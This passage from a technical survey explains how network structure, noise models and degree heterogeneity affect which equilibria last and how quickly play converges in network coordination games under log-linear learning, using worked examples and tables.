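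*On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate with bounded rationality* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2024) proves that adding a link always raises the probability of the state with the highest potential. For q below 1/2, a new link adds most to the potential when the players at both ends play 1. All-1 therefore gains at least as much potential as any other state, and its probability rises. For example, three players in a line with q = 0.3 and β = 5 all play 1 about 92 per cent of the time. Linking the two end players to make a triangle raises this to 99 per cent. On regular networks, Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of perfect coordination rises with the degree.

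### Players who revise together

The Gibbs derivation assumes that one player revises at a time. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, characterise the stochastically stable states for any rule about who revises. They keep the exponential choice rule and measure each move by its waste, which is the payoff the revising players give up compared with their best responses. For each state, they find the least total waste of a tree of moves that leads to it from every other state. The states with the smallest total are stochastically stable. On a single link at q = 0.3, leaving the all-0 state wastes 0.3 and leaving the all-1 state wastes 0.7, while the moves that complete either change waste nothing. The total is therefore 0.3 for all-1 and 0.7 for all-0, so all-1 is stochastically stable.

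With other revision rules, potential maximisers need not be the only states that last. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, give an example from Coucheney and colleagues. Two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 unless both choose B, in which case both receive 0. Their shared payoff is an exact potential, so the state where both choose B has the lowest potential. If players revise one at a time, the probability of that state goes to zero as the noise vanishes. But when both are on A, each is indifferent between A and B, so if they can revise together, both may switch to B without any waste. This makes the state where both choose B stochastically stable, although it is not an equilibrium. If each player revises independently with probability 1/2 at every step, they spend 1/33 of their time there as the noise vanishes.

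The example depends on ties. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer call an equilibrium strict if every player would do worse by switching alone. They prove that only strict equilibria can be stochastically stable if every player sometimes revises alone and every state has a path of best responses to a strict equilibrium. A network coordination game without ties has such paths, by the ascent argument.

The theorem does not determine which strict equilibrium lasts. In *Robust stochastic stability*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2012) show that the potential maximiser lasts under every revision rule if the game has two actions, is supermodular and is symmetric across players. A coordination game on a complete network meets these conditions.

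For other networks, the function V from the previous section determines which action lasts when everyone revises at every step. The flow from state x to state y is proportional to exp(βV(x, y)), and it equals the flow from y to x because V(x, y) = V(y, x). V is the potential of the doubled network, where all the copies have the same threshold, so it is highest when both copies of every player choose the risk-dominant action. That action therefore lasts whenever q differs from 1/2. At q = 1/2, a single link doubles into two separate links, which can settle on different actions, so the two players spend half their time mismatched, whatever β is.

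Games where players want to avoid one another can behave much worse. Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, considers players who each place an equal-sized job on one of several machines and want the least busy one. If the number of jobs is one less than a multiple of the number of machines, and any group may revise together, every state is stochastically stable, including the one with all the jobs on one machine. This happens because the members of a group can all move to the same quiet machine while each plays a best response. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, modify the learning rule so that potential maximisers remain stochastically stable even when players move together.

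Alós-Ferrer and Netzer also show that noisy updating can fail to select potential maximisers if the game has only a weaker kind of potential. With a weighted potential, detailed balance would require π(y)/π(x) = exp(βw_i(P(y) − P(x))) when player i moves from x to y. Two routes between the same states can then give different ratios, because the players who move along them can have different weights. This problem arises on irregular networks when payoffs are averaged over neighbours.

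Part of the result holds without an exact potential. *Log-linear dynamics and local potential* proves that the maximiser of a more general function, called a local potential, is still stochastically stable if either the payoffs or the local potential is supermodular. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that if a game is close to one with an exact potential, its stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria.

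### Mistakes that ignore their cost

In log-linear learning, mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more are rarer, but this is not true of the best-known early models. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, assumed that every player makes a mistake with the same small probability ε in every state. As ε goes to zero, which equilibrium lasts depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each one, since a change that needs k mistakes has a probability of order ε^k.

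With uniform mistakes, the network can affect which equilibria last. Suppose ten players have q = 0.3 and revise one at a time. If all the players are linked to each other, a player prefers 1 when at least three of the nine others play it. Three mistakes are enough to move play from all-0 to all-1, but the reverse takes seven, so only all-1 lasts as ε vanishes.

Suppose the same ten players form a star, with one player at the centre and nine around it. The outer players copy the centre, so a single mistake by the centre can start a change in either direction. For all-0 to become all-1, three outer players must follow before the centre gets another turn, which has probability 7/10. For the reverse change, seven must follow, which has probability 3/10. In the limit, play is at all-1 70 per cent of the time and at all-0 30 per cent of the time, so both equilibria last.

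Log-linear learning selects only all-1 on the star as well. If the centre switches action by mistake, it loses 6.3 in all-1 and 2.7 in all-0. These two errors are equally likely under uniform mistakes, but log-linear learning makes the one with the larger loss far rarer.

### Can the choice of mistakes select any equilibrium?

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that nothing justifies assuming the same mistake rate in every state. In their example, everyone plays everyone else and all players update at once. On each link, two players who both choose 1 receive 8 each, and two who both choose 0 receive 6 each. If their actions differ, the player who chooses 1 receives 0 and the player who chooses 0 receives 4. The threshold is therefore 0.6, so 0 is risk-dominant even though both players receive more when they coordinate on 1.

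With 100 players, leaving all-1 takes 40 mistakes and leaving all-0 takes 61, so all-0 lasts if mistakes are equally likely in every state. But players at all-1 already earn the highest payoff in the game and have little reason to experiment. Suppose their mistake rate is ε^a in the states from which play would return to all-1, and ε elsewhere. Leaving all-1 then has a probability of order ε^(40a), compared with ε^61 for leaving all-0. If a is greater than 61/40, or about 1.53, all-1 lasts instead.

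Bergin and Lipman prove that this is possible in general. For any long-run distribution of play without mistakes, including one concentrated on a single strict equilibrium, there are mistake rates, all going to zero, that bring the long-run distribution of noisy play as close to it as desired. The rates must go to zero at different speeds in different states. Making mistakes ten times as common in one state as in another does not change which equilibrium is selected, because a constant factor does not change which power of ε is smaller. Bergin and Lipman conclude that a theory of selection by noise must explain why people make mistakes.

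Van Damme and Weibull (2002) supply such an account in one reply, *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, where the players' own incentives determine how often they err. Players can avoid mistakes at a cost, which they weigh against the payoff they would lose. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) reports that mistakes are then rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, and argues that this comes from the players' attention to payoff losses and not from the cost of control.

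In Bergin and Lipman's example, a mistake lowers a player's payoff per link from 8 to 4 at all-1, a loss of 4, and from 6 to 0 at all-0, a loss of 6. If players take more care when they have more to lose, they make fewer mistakes at all-0, which restores the original selection. Bergin and Lipman suggest instead that players experiment less when their payoff is already high, which would mean fewer mistakes at all-1. Experiments can help settle whether mistakes depend on the size of the loss, as log-linear learning assumes, or on the level of the payoff.

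Another reply relies on the network. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, prove that when players interact locally, any given pattern of state-dependent mistakes selects the risk-dominant equilibrium once the population is large enough. A ring with q below 1/2 shows why. One mistake at all-0 is enough for action 1 to spread, because a player with one neighbour on each action prefers 1. Leaving all-1 takes n/2 mistakes if n is even, because they must break up every pair of neighbours on 1. Suppose players make mistakes at the much lower rate ε^a at all-0, and at rate ε elsewhere. All-0 can then outlast all-1 only if a is at least n/2, which is 500 for 1,000 players.

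## How the shape of the network sets the waiting time

We cannot infer from the long-run distribution of noisy play how long play takes to approach it. Suppose 14 players are all linked to one another, with q = 0.3 and β = 2. In the long run, everyone plays 1 on all but about two steps in ten million. But if everyone starts on 0, it takes about 2.2 million steps on average, or roughly 150,000 turns per player, before everyone plays 1. On a ring of 14 players, everyone plays 1 on only 28 per cent of steps in the long run, but play reaches that state far sooner.

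### The barrier

Because equilibria are local peaks of P, play can usually leave one only by passing through states where P is lower. The barrier is the smallest drop in P, measured from its value at the starting equilibrium, that allows play to reach another equilibrium.

Under the Gibbs distribution, a state whose potential is B below that of the starting equilibrium occurs exp(−βB) times as often as the equilibrium. If every route passes through such a state, play returns to the start many times before it gets across, and the waiting time grows roughly as exp(βB). The waiting time also depends on how many routes there are and how often the draw picks the right players, but these factors matter less as β grows.

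The table follows P for the 14 players as they switch to 1. On the ring they switch side by side.

| Players on 1 | P on the ring | P on the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −3.9 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −6.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −8.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −9.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −9.5 |
| 6 | 1.4 | −8.4 |
| 14 | 5.6 | 36.4 |

When the ring moves from all-0 to all-1, only the first player switches at a loss. Each later player already has a neighbour on 1 and gains at least 0.4 by switching, so the barrier is 0.6 however long the ring is. The barrier from all-1 back to all-0 is much higher, at 6.2, and it rises by 0.4 with each extra player.

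On the complete network, P depends only on how many players are on 1, so it changes in the same way along every direct route. Four players must switch at a loss before a fifth gains by switching, and the barrier is 9.6. The barrier grows roughly as q²n²/2 and reaches 36.9 with 28 players.

At β = 2, exp(βB) is about 3 for the ring and about 200 million for the complete network. The average wait on the complete network is 2.2 million steps, which is shorter than 200 million mainly because any of 1,001 groups of four players can make the necessary mistakes.

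### Few neighbours or nearby neighbours

Ellison drew attention to this contrast in a model with uniform mistakes and simultaneous updating. Suppose 100 players all start on action 0, with q = 0.3 and a mistake rate of 5 per cent. On a ring, the chance that some pair of neighbours makes a mistake in the same period is about 21 per cent, and action 1 can then spread from that pair by best responses. On a complete network, at least 30 players must make a mistake in the same period before action 1 can spread this way, and the probability of that is below one in 10^15.

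Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, show that the wait depends on how the links are arranged, so having few neighbours is not enough to make it short. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and q = 0.3. If players stand in a ring and each is linked to the nearest two on each side, the barrier is 1.4 for any number of players. If the links are random, the barrier grows in proportion to the number of players.

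Their theorem gives the time that log-linear learning takes to reach all-1 from the worst starting state when q is below 1/2. For a fixed network, as β goes to infinity, this time is exp(βB) up to factors that grow more slowly than any exponential in β, where B is the largest barrier that play faces from any start. They also prove that at least one easiest route from the worst start never requires a player to switch back to 0, so B can be found by comparing the orders in which players can switch to 1.

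The starting state with the longest wait is not always all-0. Suppose one link joins a ring of 100 players to a complete network of 14. The ring soon switches to 1, which raises P to 39.7. The other 14 players are still on 0, and P must fall by 8.9 before they can follow. That drop makes the wait long, even though P never falls below its value at all-0. Montanari and Saberi conclude that densely linked groups with only loose ties to everyone else dominate the waiting time.

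### Grids, random networks and small worlds

On a square grid, action 1 has to form a cluster large enough to grow. If each player needs two neighbours on 1 to adopt it, a finite cluster can never spread beyond the smallest rectangle that encloses it without noise. With noise, a single player who switches to 1 by mistake next to a filled rectangle can lead the rest of that row to switch in turn, because each player has one neighbour on 1 in the rectangle and gains a second when the player beside it switches.

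At q = 0.3 the barrier on a large grid is 1.6, reached when three players are on 1. At q = 0.4 the first player in a new row lowers P by 0.6 and each later one raises it by 0.4, so a row raises P overall only if it has at least three players. Smaller clusters tend to shrink. The barrier is now 3.2, reached when seven players are on 1, but it still does not depend on the size of the grid. Physicists call this process nucleation.

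Montanari and Saberi extend the result to any network whose players have positions in a space of fixed dimension, with links only over short distances and a limited number of players per unit of volume. If q is below 1/2, the barrier stays bounded as the network grows, but the bound rises as q approaches 1/2.

Random networks in which everyone has k neighbours are, by contrast, expanders with high probability, so every group up to some fraction of the population has a number of outside links proportional to its size. A group that switches to 1 therefore has many mismatched links, whichever people it contains. If q is above 1/k, the barrier grows at least in proportion to n, and the waiting time grows exponentially with n.

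Small-world networks add random long links to a grid of dimension d, and the chance of a long link between two players is proportional to distance^(−r). If r is below d, long links are common, and the barrier again grows at least in proportion to n if the pull towards action 1 is weak enough. If r is at least d, action 1 can spread through most of the network, but small, densely linked regions resist switching at the end. The barrier is then at least of order log n / log log n if each player has enough long links and the pull is weak enough.

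These long waits arise only if play has to reach the global maximum of the potential. Noise-free improvement still reaches some equilibrium quickly. *Dynamics in Network Interaction Games* (Hoefer and Suri, 2011) proves a polynomial bound on the time this takes, even if unlinked players also play a two-action game with each other, which may differ from the one linked players play.

### How long play remembers its start

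A population can reach all-1 while its play still depends on where it started. At q = 1/2, all-0 and all-1 are equally likely in the long run, so a population that starts at all-1 is already at a maximum of the potential. But its play follows the long-run distribution only after enough time has passed that the population is about as likely to be at all-0 as at all-1.

*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* measures the waiting time by the mixing time, the number of steps after which, from every start, the probability of any set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. Any set of states with at most half the long-run probability gives a lower bound. If play in the long-run distribution, given that it is inside the set, leaves on the next step with probability b, the mixing time is at least 1/(4b).

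For the ring at q = 1/2, the set can contain only the all-1 state. A player who switches away loses 1, so b is 1/(1 + e^β) and the mixing time is at least (1 + e^β)/4. The paper also proves an upper bound of order n log n × e^β, but only for q = 1/2. This bound is polynomial in n for any fixed β. On the complete network, the mixing time is exponential in βn² for every q strictly between 0 and 1.

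The same paper gives a more general limit for every game with an exact potential. With two actions, the mixing time is at most of order n × exp(βR) × (βR + n), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the potential. This limit can be far too high. On the ring of 14 at q = 0.3, R is 9.8 although the barrier is only 0.6, because R also counts states that play need never visit, such as the one where every second player is on 1.

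A limit based on the network's cutwidth comes closer. Each arrangement of the players in a line has a maximum number of links crossing any one point, and the cutwidth is the smallest such maximum over all arrangements. It is 2 for a ring and 49 for a complete network of 14 players. At q = 1/2, the barrier between all-0 and all-1 is half the cutwidth. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that the mixing time is at most exponential in β times the cutwidth, even if players also have their own leanings. They show that this dependence is essentially tight on complete networks for almost any β, and on every network once β is large enough.

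When a game has no competing equilibria, the mixing time can stay bounded as the noise falls. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* gives an upper limit that does not depend on β for games in which every player has an action that is best whatever the others do. The mixing time can still be exponential in the number of players.

### When enough noise makes every network fast

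When people try a new action fairly often, it can spread without a rare run of mistakes. Kreindler and Young (2012) prove in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* that action 1 can then spread quickly on every network. They measure its advantage by α = 1/q − 2. If both players on a link get a payoff of zero when their actions differ, α is the proportion by which the payoff from matching on 1 exceeds the payoff from matching on 0. The error rate in their model depends on the share of neighbours playing 1, so a player with a thousand neighbours who all play 0 errs as often as a player with two such neighbours. If the error rate when all neighbours play 0 is at least 5 per cent and α is above 0.83, which means that q is below about 0.35, then the expected time until half the population, weighted by degree, plays 1 has an upper bound that is the same for every network.

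The proof is based on the average change in the share of players playing 1. Let f(x) be the probability that a revising player chooses 1 when a share x of their neighbours play it. This function is S-shaped, and Kreindler and Young draw the highest convex curve that never rises above it. Let y be the degree-weighted share of the population playing 1. The share of each player's neighbours playing 1, averaged across players with the same weights, also equals y. Because the curve is convex, the degree-weighted average probability of choosing 1 is at least the curve's height at y, wherever those playing 1 are in the network.

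Suppose the curve's height at x = 1/2 is 1/2 + μ, with μ above zero. Then the share on 1 rises on average whenever it is below one half, and the expected time to reach one half is at most 1/μ turns per player. At q = 0.3 and an error rate of 5 per cent, μ is about 0.012, so the bound is about 82 turns per player. If everyone has the same degree, a sharper argument lowers the bound to about 35. For this q, μ is not positive at error rates below about 3.6 per cent, so the bound no longer applies.

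Kreindler and Young's result is compatible with that of Montanari and Saberi, who find exponentially long waits when q = 0.3 on a random network where each player has four neighbours. Montanari and Saberi fix the network and let the noise vanish, whereas Kreindler and Young fix the noise and allow a network of any size. On a complete network, an error rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a β of about 9.8/(n − 1), because a player's possible loss grows with the number of neighbours. The barrier grows as n², so β times the barrier grows only as 0.44n. The number of groups containing 30 per cent of the players grows as about exp(0.61n), which is faster than exp(0.44n), so play does not have to wait for one particular group to make the necessary mistakes.

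The two results also measure the time to different events. With a fixed amount of noise, a very large population almost never has all its players on 1 at once, even on a ring, so the time to reach all-1 would be a poor measure of how fast the action spreads. The time until the share of players on 1 reaches one half is more useful, although on a star the degree-weighted share reaches one half as soon as the centre switches.

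Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, count every player equally. Their limit also covers one-way influence and networks whose links change over time. It depends on a straight line L that meets the response function f at x = 1, lies nowhere above it, and is as high as possible at x = 0. If L(0) is positive and L crosses the diagonal at a share p, the expected time to reach any target share s below p is at most

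(7.2 / L(0)) × (1 + ln(p / (p − s)))

turns per player. At q = 0.3 and an error rate of 5 per cent, this gives about 490 turns for a target of one half. That is much higher than 82, but the result holds for many more networks.

The proof replaces f with the lower line L, which can only slow the spread of action 1. A player who follows L behaves as if they sometimes tossed a coin that gives 1 with probability p, and otherwise copied a randomly chosen neighbour. Each action can then be traced back through a chain of copying to a coin toss or to the starting state. After enough time, most chains end in a coin toss, whatever the network looks like. The argument fails if L(0) is negative, which happens when the noise is too small or the advantage of action 1 is too slight compared with the benefit of matching.

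### Why long links speed a disease and slow a convention

News, like a disease, can spread through a single contact. Suppose 1,000 people each have four neighbours, and everyone who has heard some news tells all their neighbours in the next round. If they stand in a ring and know the nearest two people on each side, the news takes 250 rounds to reach everyone. If their links are random, it takes only a handful of rounds, because the news can reach up to 4 people in the first round, 12 more in the second and 36 more in the third. Links between people who already share neighbours do little to speed the spread, because they mostly carry the news to someone who would have heard it anyway.

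In the coordination game with q = 0.3, a player with four neighbours does better playing 1 only if at least two of them play 1. On the ring, the player next to a run of 1s has two neighbours in the run and gains by switching to 1. If a link to a distant part of the ring replaces one of these two links, that player has only one neighbour in the run and stays on 0. The player at the other end of the new link sees one 1 and three 0s, and also stays on 0. Overlap between neighbourhoods makes some links redundant for spreading news, but it lets a small group keep a new action and pass it on.

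The reversal depends on the threshold q. If q is below 1/D, where D is the highest degree, one neighbour playing action 1 is enough for anyone to prefer it, and long links help it spread just as they help a disease. Kreindler and Young cite an earlier proof by Peyton Young that diffusion is then fast on every network with that highest degree. On random networks where everyone has k neighbours, Montanari and Saberi's exponential waits begin at the same value, 1/k.

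On the random networks where Dall'Asta finds that best-response play gets stuck, full coordination on 1 can still be stochastically stable, even well beyond the range in which a few players can set off a cascade.

Distance in the network also matters for noise-free play. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* compares many kinds of network and reports that average path length is a good indicator of how best-response play behaves. It also finds that players who want to match generally take longer to settle than players who want to differ. Those times measure how soon play reaches any equilibrium, so they exclude the wait to cross a barrier.

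## What changes when players have different numbers of neighbours

If players add up their payoffs over neighbours, P is an exact potential on every network with two-way links, even when players have different numbers of neighbours. This can fail only when each player's payoff is the average over neighbours.

A coordination game can have an exact potential even when players have different numbers of neighbours. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games*, can give the opposite impression, because they prove that their game has an exact potential on regular networks and consider no others. In their game, player i gains 1/d_i from each neighbour who joins i on action 1, where d_i is i's number of neighbours, so the total benefit is an average. Their game needs a regular network because of this division. In *On the role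 of network structure in learning to coordinate with bounded rationality*, Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024) dropped the division and found an exact potential on irregular networks too.

### Dividing by the degree

If players average their payoffs over their neighbours, the standard form becomes x_i(n_i/d_i − q), which is u_i/d_i. When player i switches, i's payoff changes by 1/d_i times the change in P, so P is a weighted potential with weight 1/d_i.

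Dividing a gain by a positive number does not change its sign, so every player has the same best response as before, and the equilibria and improvement paths stay the same. All the earlier results about players who follow their best responses exactly therefore still hold, including the limits on how long they keep switching.

An exact potential also requires the interaction weights k_ij and k_ji to be equal on every link. Under averaging, a neighbour who switches to 1 raises i's gain by 1/d_i, so the two weights on a link are equal only if both players have the same degree. If this holds on every link of a connected network, all players have the same degree. An exact potential therefore exists only if the network is regular, and it is then P/K, where K is the common degree. Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization*,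 prove more generally that when links differ in strength, the game has an exact potential if and only if each link has the same strength in both directions.

### A star with three leaves

Suppose a central player is linked to three others, the leaves, who have no other links. A match is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth 0. Everyone starts on action 0, and the centre and one leaf then go through a four-step cycle while the other two leaves stay on 0.

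| Step | Mover's change, summed payoffs | Mover's change, averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Centre switches to 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Leaf switches to 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Centre returns to 0 | +1 | +1/3 |
| Leaf returns to 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 4/3 |

In the third step, the centre loses one match and gains two. Averaging divides the centre's payoff changes by three but leaves the leaf's as they are, so the changes no longer cancel and the game fails Monderer and Shapley's test.

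This matters once players make mistakes, because under log-linear learning the probability flows between each pair of states can balance only in a game that passes the test. Balance would require a particular ratio of probabilities at each step of this cycle. These ratios should multiply to 1 around the cycle, but they multiply to exp(4β/3), or about 55 at β = 3, so the Gibbs formula fails.

In the long run at β = 3, all four players agree on about 81 per cent of steps, compared with 86 per cent if they add up their payoffs. The centre switches away from full agreement on about 0.96 per cent of steps, but switches straight back to rejoin all three leaves on only 0.25 per cent. More often, a leaf switches next to match the centre. Play therefore keeps circulating in one direction, with the centre switching before the leaves.

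Letting all players revise at once does not restore the balance. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* proves that, under simultaneous logit choice, the flows balance only in games where each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from their links and the game on each link has an exact potential.

### A separate noise level for each player

Another way to describe the failure starts from the choice rule, which multiplies β by the gain. Since

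β × (gain / d_i) = (β / d_i) × gain,

a player who averages payoffs behaves exactly like a player who adds them up but has a noise parameter of β/d_i. In the star at β = 3, the leaves choose as if β were 3 and the centre as if it were 1. The Gibbs formula has room for only one β, so it cannot describe both. It would fail in the same way if players added up their payoffs but differed in care for some other reason. Conversely, if players who average had noise parameters proportional to their degrees, the two differences would cancel and the Gibbs distribution would return.

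Unequal noise can also change how large populations behave. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) finds that when all players are equally noisy, miscoordination under logit choice lasts only if the noise is implausibly high. When noise levels differ between players, miscoordination can last at much lower noise, for example when 55 per cent of players have a noise level of 0.55 and the rest have 0.01.

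*Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality* (2026) models a very large network of humans and machines, each type with its own β. Each player's probability of choosing 1 moves steadily towards the logit response. Even with unequal noise, a single function rises along every such path. One such function is the potential plus each player's entropy, a measure of how random their choice is, divided by that player's β. The probabilities can therefore settle in the model, even though noisy play in a finite population circulates.

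Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Priority Coordination Games*, measure how far a game is from having an exact potential by splitting its payoff changes into a part that a potential can represent and a remainder that circulates. In the star, the best-fitting potential assigns a match a value of 2/3, halfway between the 1 it is worth to a leaf and the 1/3 it is worth to the centre. The remainder accounts for one fifth of the squared payoff changes.

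They also prove that for β close to zero, the long-run distribution is the Gibbs distribution of this best-fitting potential, up to an error of order β². For the star at β = 0.3, this approximation predicts full agreement on 16.6 per cent of steps, and the true figure is 16.8 per cent. At β = 3, it predicts 68 per cent, and the true figure is 81 per cent.

### More links for less careful players

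Wang and colleagues re-prove a 2024 result that, when payoffs are summed over neighbours, each added link raises the long-run probability of the risk-dominant state. Players with more links can therefore reach the same level of coordination with a lower β.

Wang and colleagues also bound the β that is needed when everyone has K neighbours. Let q be below 1/2, so that the target is all-1. If m players are on 1, at most mK/2 links can join two of them, because each has only K links and every such link uses up one from each end. Hence P is at most K(1/2 − q)m. Putting this limit into the denominator of the Gibbs formula for n players gives

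Pr(all-1) ≥ (1 / (1 + exp(−βK(1/2 − q))))^n.

To guarantee a probability of 1 − δ, it is therefore enough that

β ≥ −ln((1 − δ)^(−1/n) − 1) / (K(1/2 − q)).

For 14 players, q = 0.3 and a probability of 90 per cent, the numerator is about 4.89 and the denominator is 0.2K. The bound is about 6.1 at K = 4 and 3.1 at K = 8, so doubling the number of neighbours halves the bound.

Wang and colleagues state that the smallest sufficient β is itself proportional to 1/K, but their proof shows this only for the bound. In this example, the exact values come close to that pattern and are much lower than the bound:

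| Network of 14 players | K | Bound on β | β actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 12.2 | 3.67 |
| Complete | 13 | 1.88 | 0.54 |

The bound is too high because it uses a drop in potential of only 0.2K for a player playing 0. When everyone plays 1 on 90 per cent of steps, most of the other steps have just one player playing 0, which lowers the potential by 0.7K. Counting only the steps with one player playing 0 gives a required β of about 6.9/K.

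### Spreading the links evenly

Suppose a designer has a fixed number of links to place. The potential of all-1 is 1 − 2q per link wherever the links go, so networks differ only in the denominator of the Gibbs formula, the sum of exp(βP) over all states. The best network minimizes this sum.

When β is close to zero, the sum depends on how much P varies from state to state. If all states are weighted equally, Wang and colleagues find that the variance of P is

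(number of links)/16 + (1/4 − q/2)² × (sum of d_i²).

Because the number of links fixes the sum of the degrees, the sum of their squares is smallest when the degrees are as equal as possible. Very noisy players therefore coordinate best on a regular network, or on a nearly regular one if the degrees cannot all be equal.

For intermediate β, the paper shows that regular networks maximize a lower bound on the probability, but it leaves open whether they maximize the probability itself. Zhang and Vasconcelos had claimed in 2024 that a regular network has a higher probability than any irregular network with the same number of players and links, at every β. They argued that a smaller variance of P makes the sum of exponentials smaller. But at high β, the few states with the highest potential dominate that sum, and one can infer little about them from the variance.

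An example with ten players, 15 links, q = 0.49 and β = 10 shows that the general claim is false. In one regular network, a single link joins two groups of five, and everyone plays 1 on 95.0 per cent of steps. The groups sometimes settle on different actions, which mismatches only that link. The Petersen graph also has ten players with three neighbours each, but it has no such bottleneck. Moving one end of one of its links leaves one player with two neighbours and another with four, and on this irregular network everyone plays 1 on 95.3 per cent of steps.

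Wang and colleagues also conclude that regular networks are best at every β if the number of players is large enough and no player has too large a share of the links. Their proof approximates the distribution of P over all states by a bell curve. This describes typical states well, but at a fixed β the sum of exponentials can depend on rare states with very high potential. When each player has six neighbours and q = 0.3, the approximation gives all-1 a probability above 1 once β exceeds about 0.58. Adding players does not fix this, because every term in the exponent grows in proportion to n. The proof therefore supports the conclusion only for low β.

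Within that range, the approximation gives a useful estimate of what the paper calls the price of irregularity. The logarithm of the ratio between the regular network's probability and the irregular one's is about

(β²/2) × (1/4 − q/2)² × n × (variance of the degrees).

With 14 players, 42 links, q = 0.3 and β = 0.3, the probability of all-1 is only about 2.5 per cent higher (in relative terms) on a regular network than on an irregular one with a degree variance of 4. This advantage grows with the square of β and disappears at q = 1/2. In simulations, regular networks did better than randomly generated irregular ones, both with 14 players and 42 links and with 20 players and 100 links.

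Evenness is also favoured when a designer can choose the strength of each link but total strength is penalised. *Optimal Teaming* proves that in this case one best design links every pair equally strongly, and that the best strength falls as β rises.

### When extra links stop helping

The 1/K bound depends on summing payoffs over neighbours. If payoffs are averaged instead, β becomes β/K on a regular network, and K cancels out of the bound. The β that the 14 players need for 90 per cent is then at most 24.4, whether they have four neighbours or eight.

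Suppose four players are on a ring with q = 0.3, and β is chosen for each kind of payoff so that both give the same long-run distribution, with everyone playing 1 on 83 per cent of steps. Adding the two diagonals makes the network complete and raises that share to 97 per cent with summed payoffs, but only to 84 per cent with averaged payoffs. For very noisy players who average, the formula of Lin and colleagues implies that the network makes no difference to first order in β, as long as everyone has a neighbour. This is because each link contributes in proportion to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, and these terms add up to the number of players.

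Zhang and Vasconcelos (2023) find cases where more links make coordination less likely. In their model, players average the benefits of a joint task, but the task's cost still grows with the number of neighbours. In the present notation, the threshold is q = Kθ/n, where θ is the difficulty of the task, so adding links changes the game as well as the network. With 20 players and θ = 3, the threshold is 0.3 at K = 2, 0.45 at K = 3 and 0.6 at K = 4. The probability of the risk-dominant state first falls as q approaches 1/2 and the two actions become nearly equal, then rises with K only from K = 4.

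Whether more links help therefore depends on whether people with more neighbours choose more carefully. If payoffs are summed over neighbours, they do, because they have more at stake. Kreindler and Young and Arieli and colleagues instead assume that a player's choice depends on the share of neighbours playing 1, as it does when payoffs are averaged. This helps explain why their limits on waiting times can hold however many neighbours each player has.

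Even with summed payoffs, a dense network can take far longer than a ring to leave all-0 at the same β, because its barrier is higher. For the 14 players on a complete network, the average wait at β = 2 was 2.2 million steps. But players with more links can use a lower β. At β = 0.54, just enough for 90 per cent, the same players reach all-1 from all-0 in about 97 steps on average, or about seven turns each.

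This remedy fails in large populations. For 1,000 players on a complete network, a β of about 0.013 is enough for everyone to play 1 on 90 per cent of steps in the long run. But if they all start on 0, a player chooses 1 by mistake on only about 2 per cent of turns. These mistakes are so rare that the average wait for a general move to action 1 exceeds 10^20 steps.

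## Unequal preferences, unequal stakes and one-way influence

When players average their payoffs, the interaction weights at the two ends of a link can differ, but best responses stay the same, so play still stops. Some other asymmetries are also harmless, while others can keep play from ever stopping. We can tell which are which by comparing k_ij with k_ji on each link, the amounts by which each player's gain from choosing 1 rises when the other switches from 0 to 1.

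### Different preferences

In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera (action 1) and the other football (action 0). Each receives 2 if they go together to that person's favourite, 1 if they go together to the other event, and 0 if they go alone. The opera lover has a threshold of 1/3 and the football fan a threshold of 2/3. If the football fan switches to the opera, the opera lover's gain from choosing it rises from −1 to 2. If the opera lover switches to the opera, the football fan's gain from choosing it rises from −2 to 1. Both interaction weights are therefore 3 despite the different thresholds, so the game has an exact potential.

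Preferences affect only the players' own leanings, which cancel in the cycle test. When each player i has a threshold q_i and every weight is 1, the potential is

P = (links with both ends playing 1) − (sum of q_i d_i x_i).

Improvement paths therefore still end, and log-linear learning still selects the states where P is highest. For the couple, the two joint outcomes tie for the highest P. In larger populations, P can be highest in a state where the players disagree.

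Neary (2012), in *Competing conventions*, studies two groups whose members all interact with one another. Everyone wants to match, but group A would rather match on 1 and group B on 0. In the present notation, a match on 1 pays a member of A 1 − q_A and a match on 0 pays q_A, where q_A is below 1/2. Members of B have the same payoffs with q_B, which is above 1/2. Mismatches pay nothing. Every interaction weight is then 1. If m_A members of A and m_B members of B play 1, and m is their total among N players,

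P = m(m − 1)/2 − (N − 1)(q_A m_A + q_B m_B).

Each additional member of a group who switches to 1 adds more to P than the one before. P is therefore highest when all members of each group make the same choice, which leaves only four states to compare. *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) uses groups of 11 and 9 with q_A = 0.43 and q_B = 0.67. The last column gives P for the same groups with stronger preferences.

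| State | P at q_A = 0.43, q_B = 0.67 | P at q_A = 0.2, q_B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All on 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All on 1 | −14.4 | 11.4 |
| A on 1, B on 0 | −34.9 | 13.2 |
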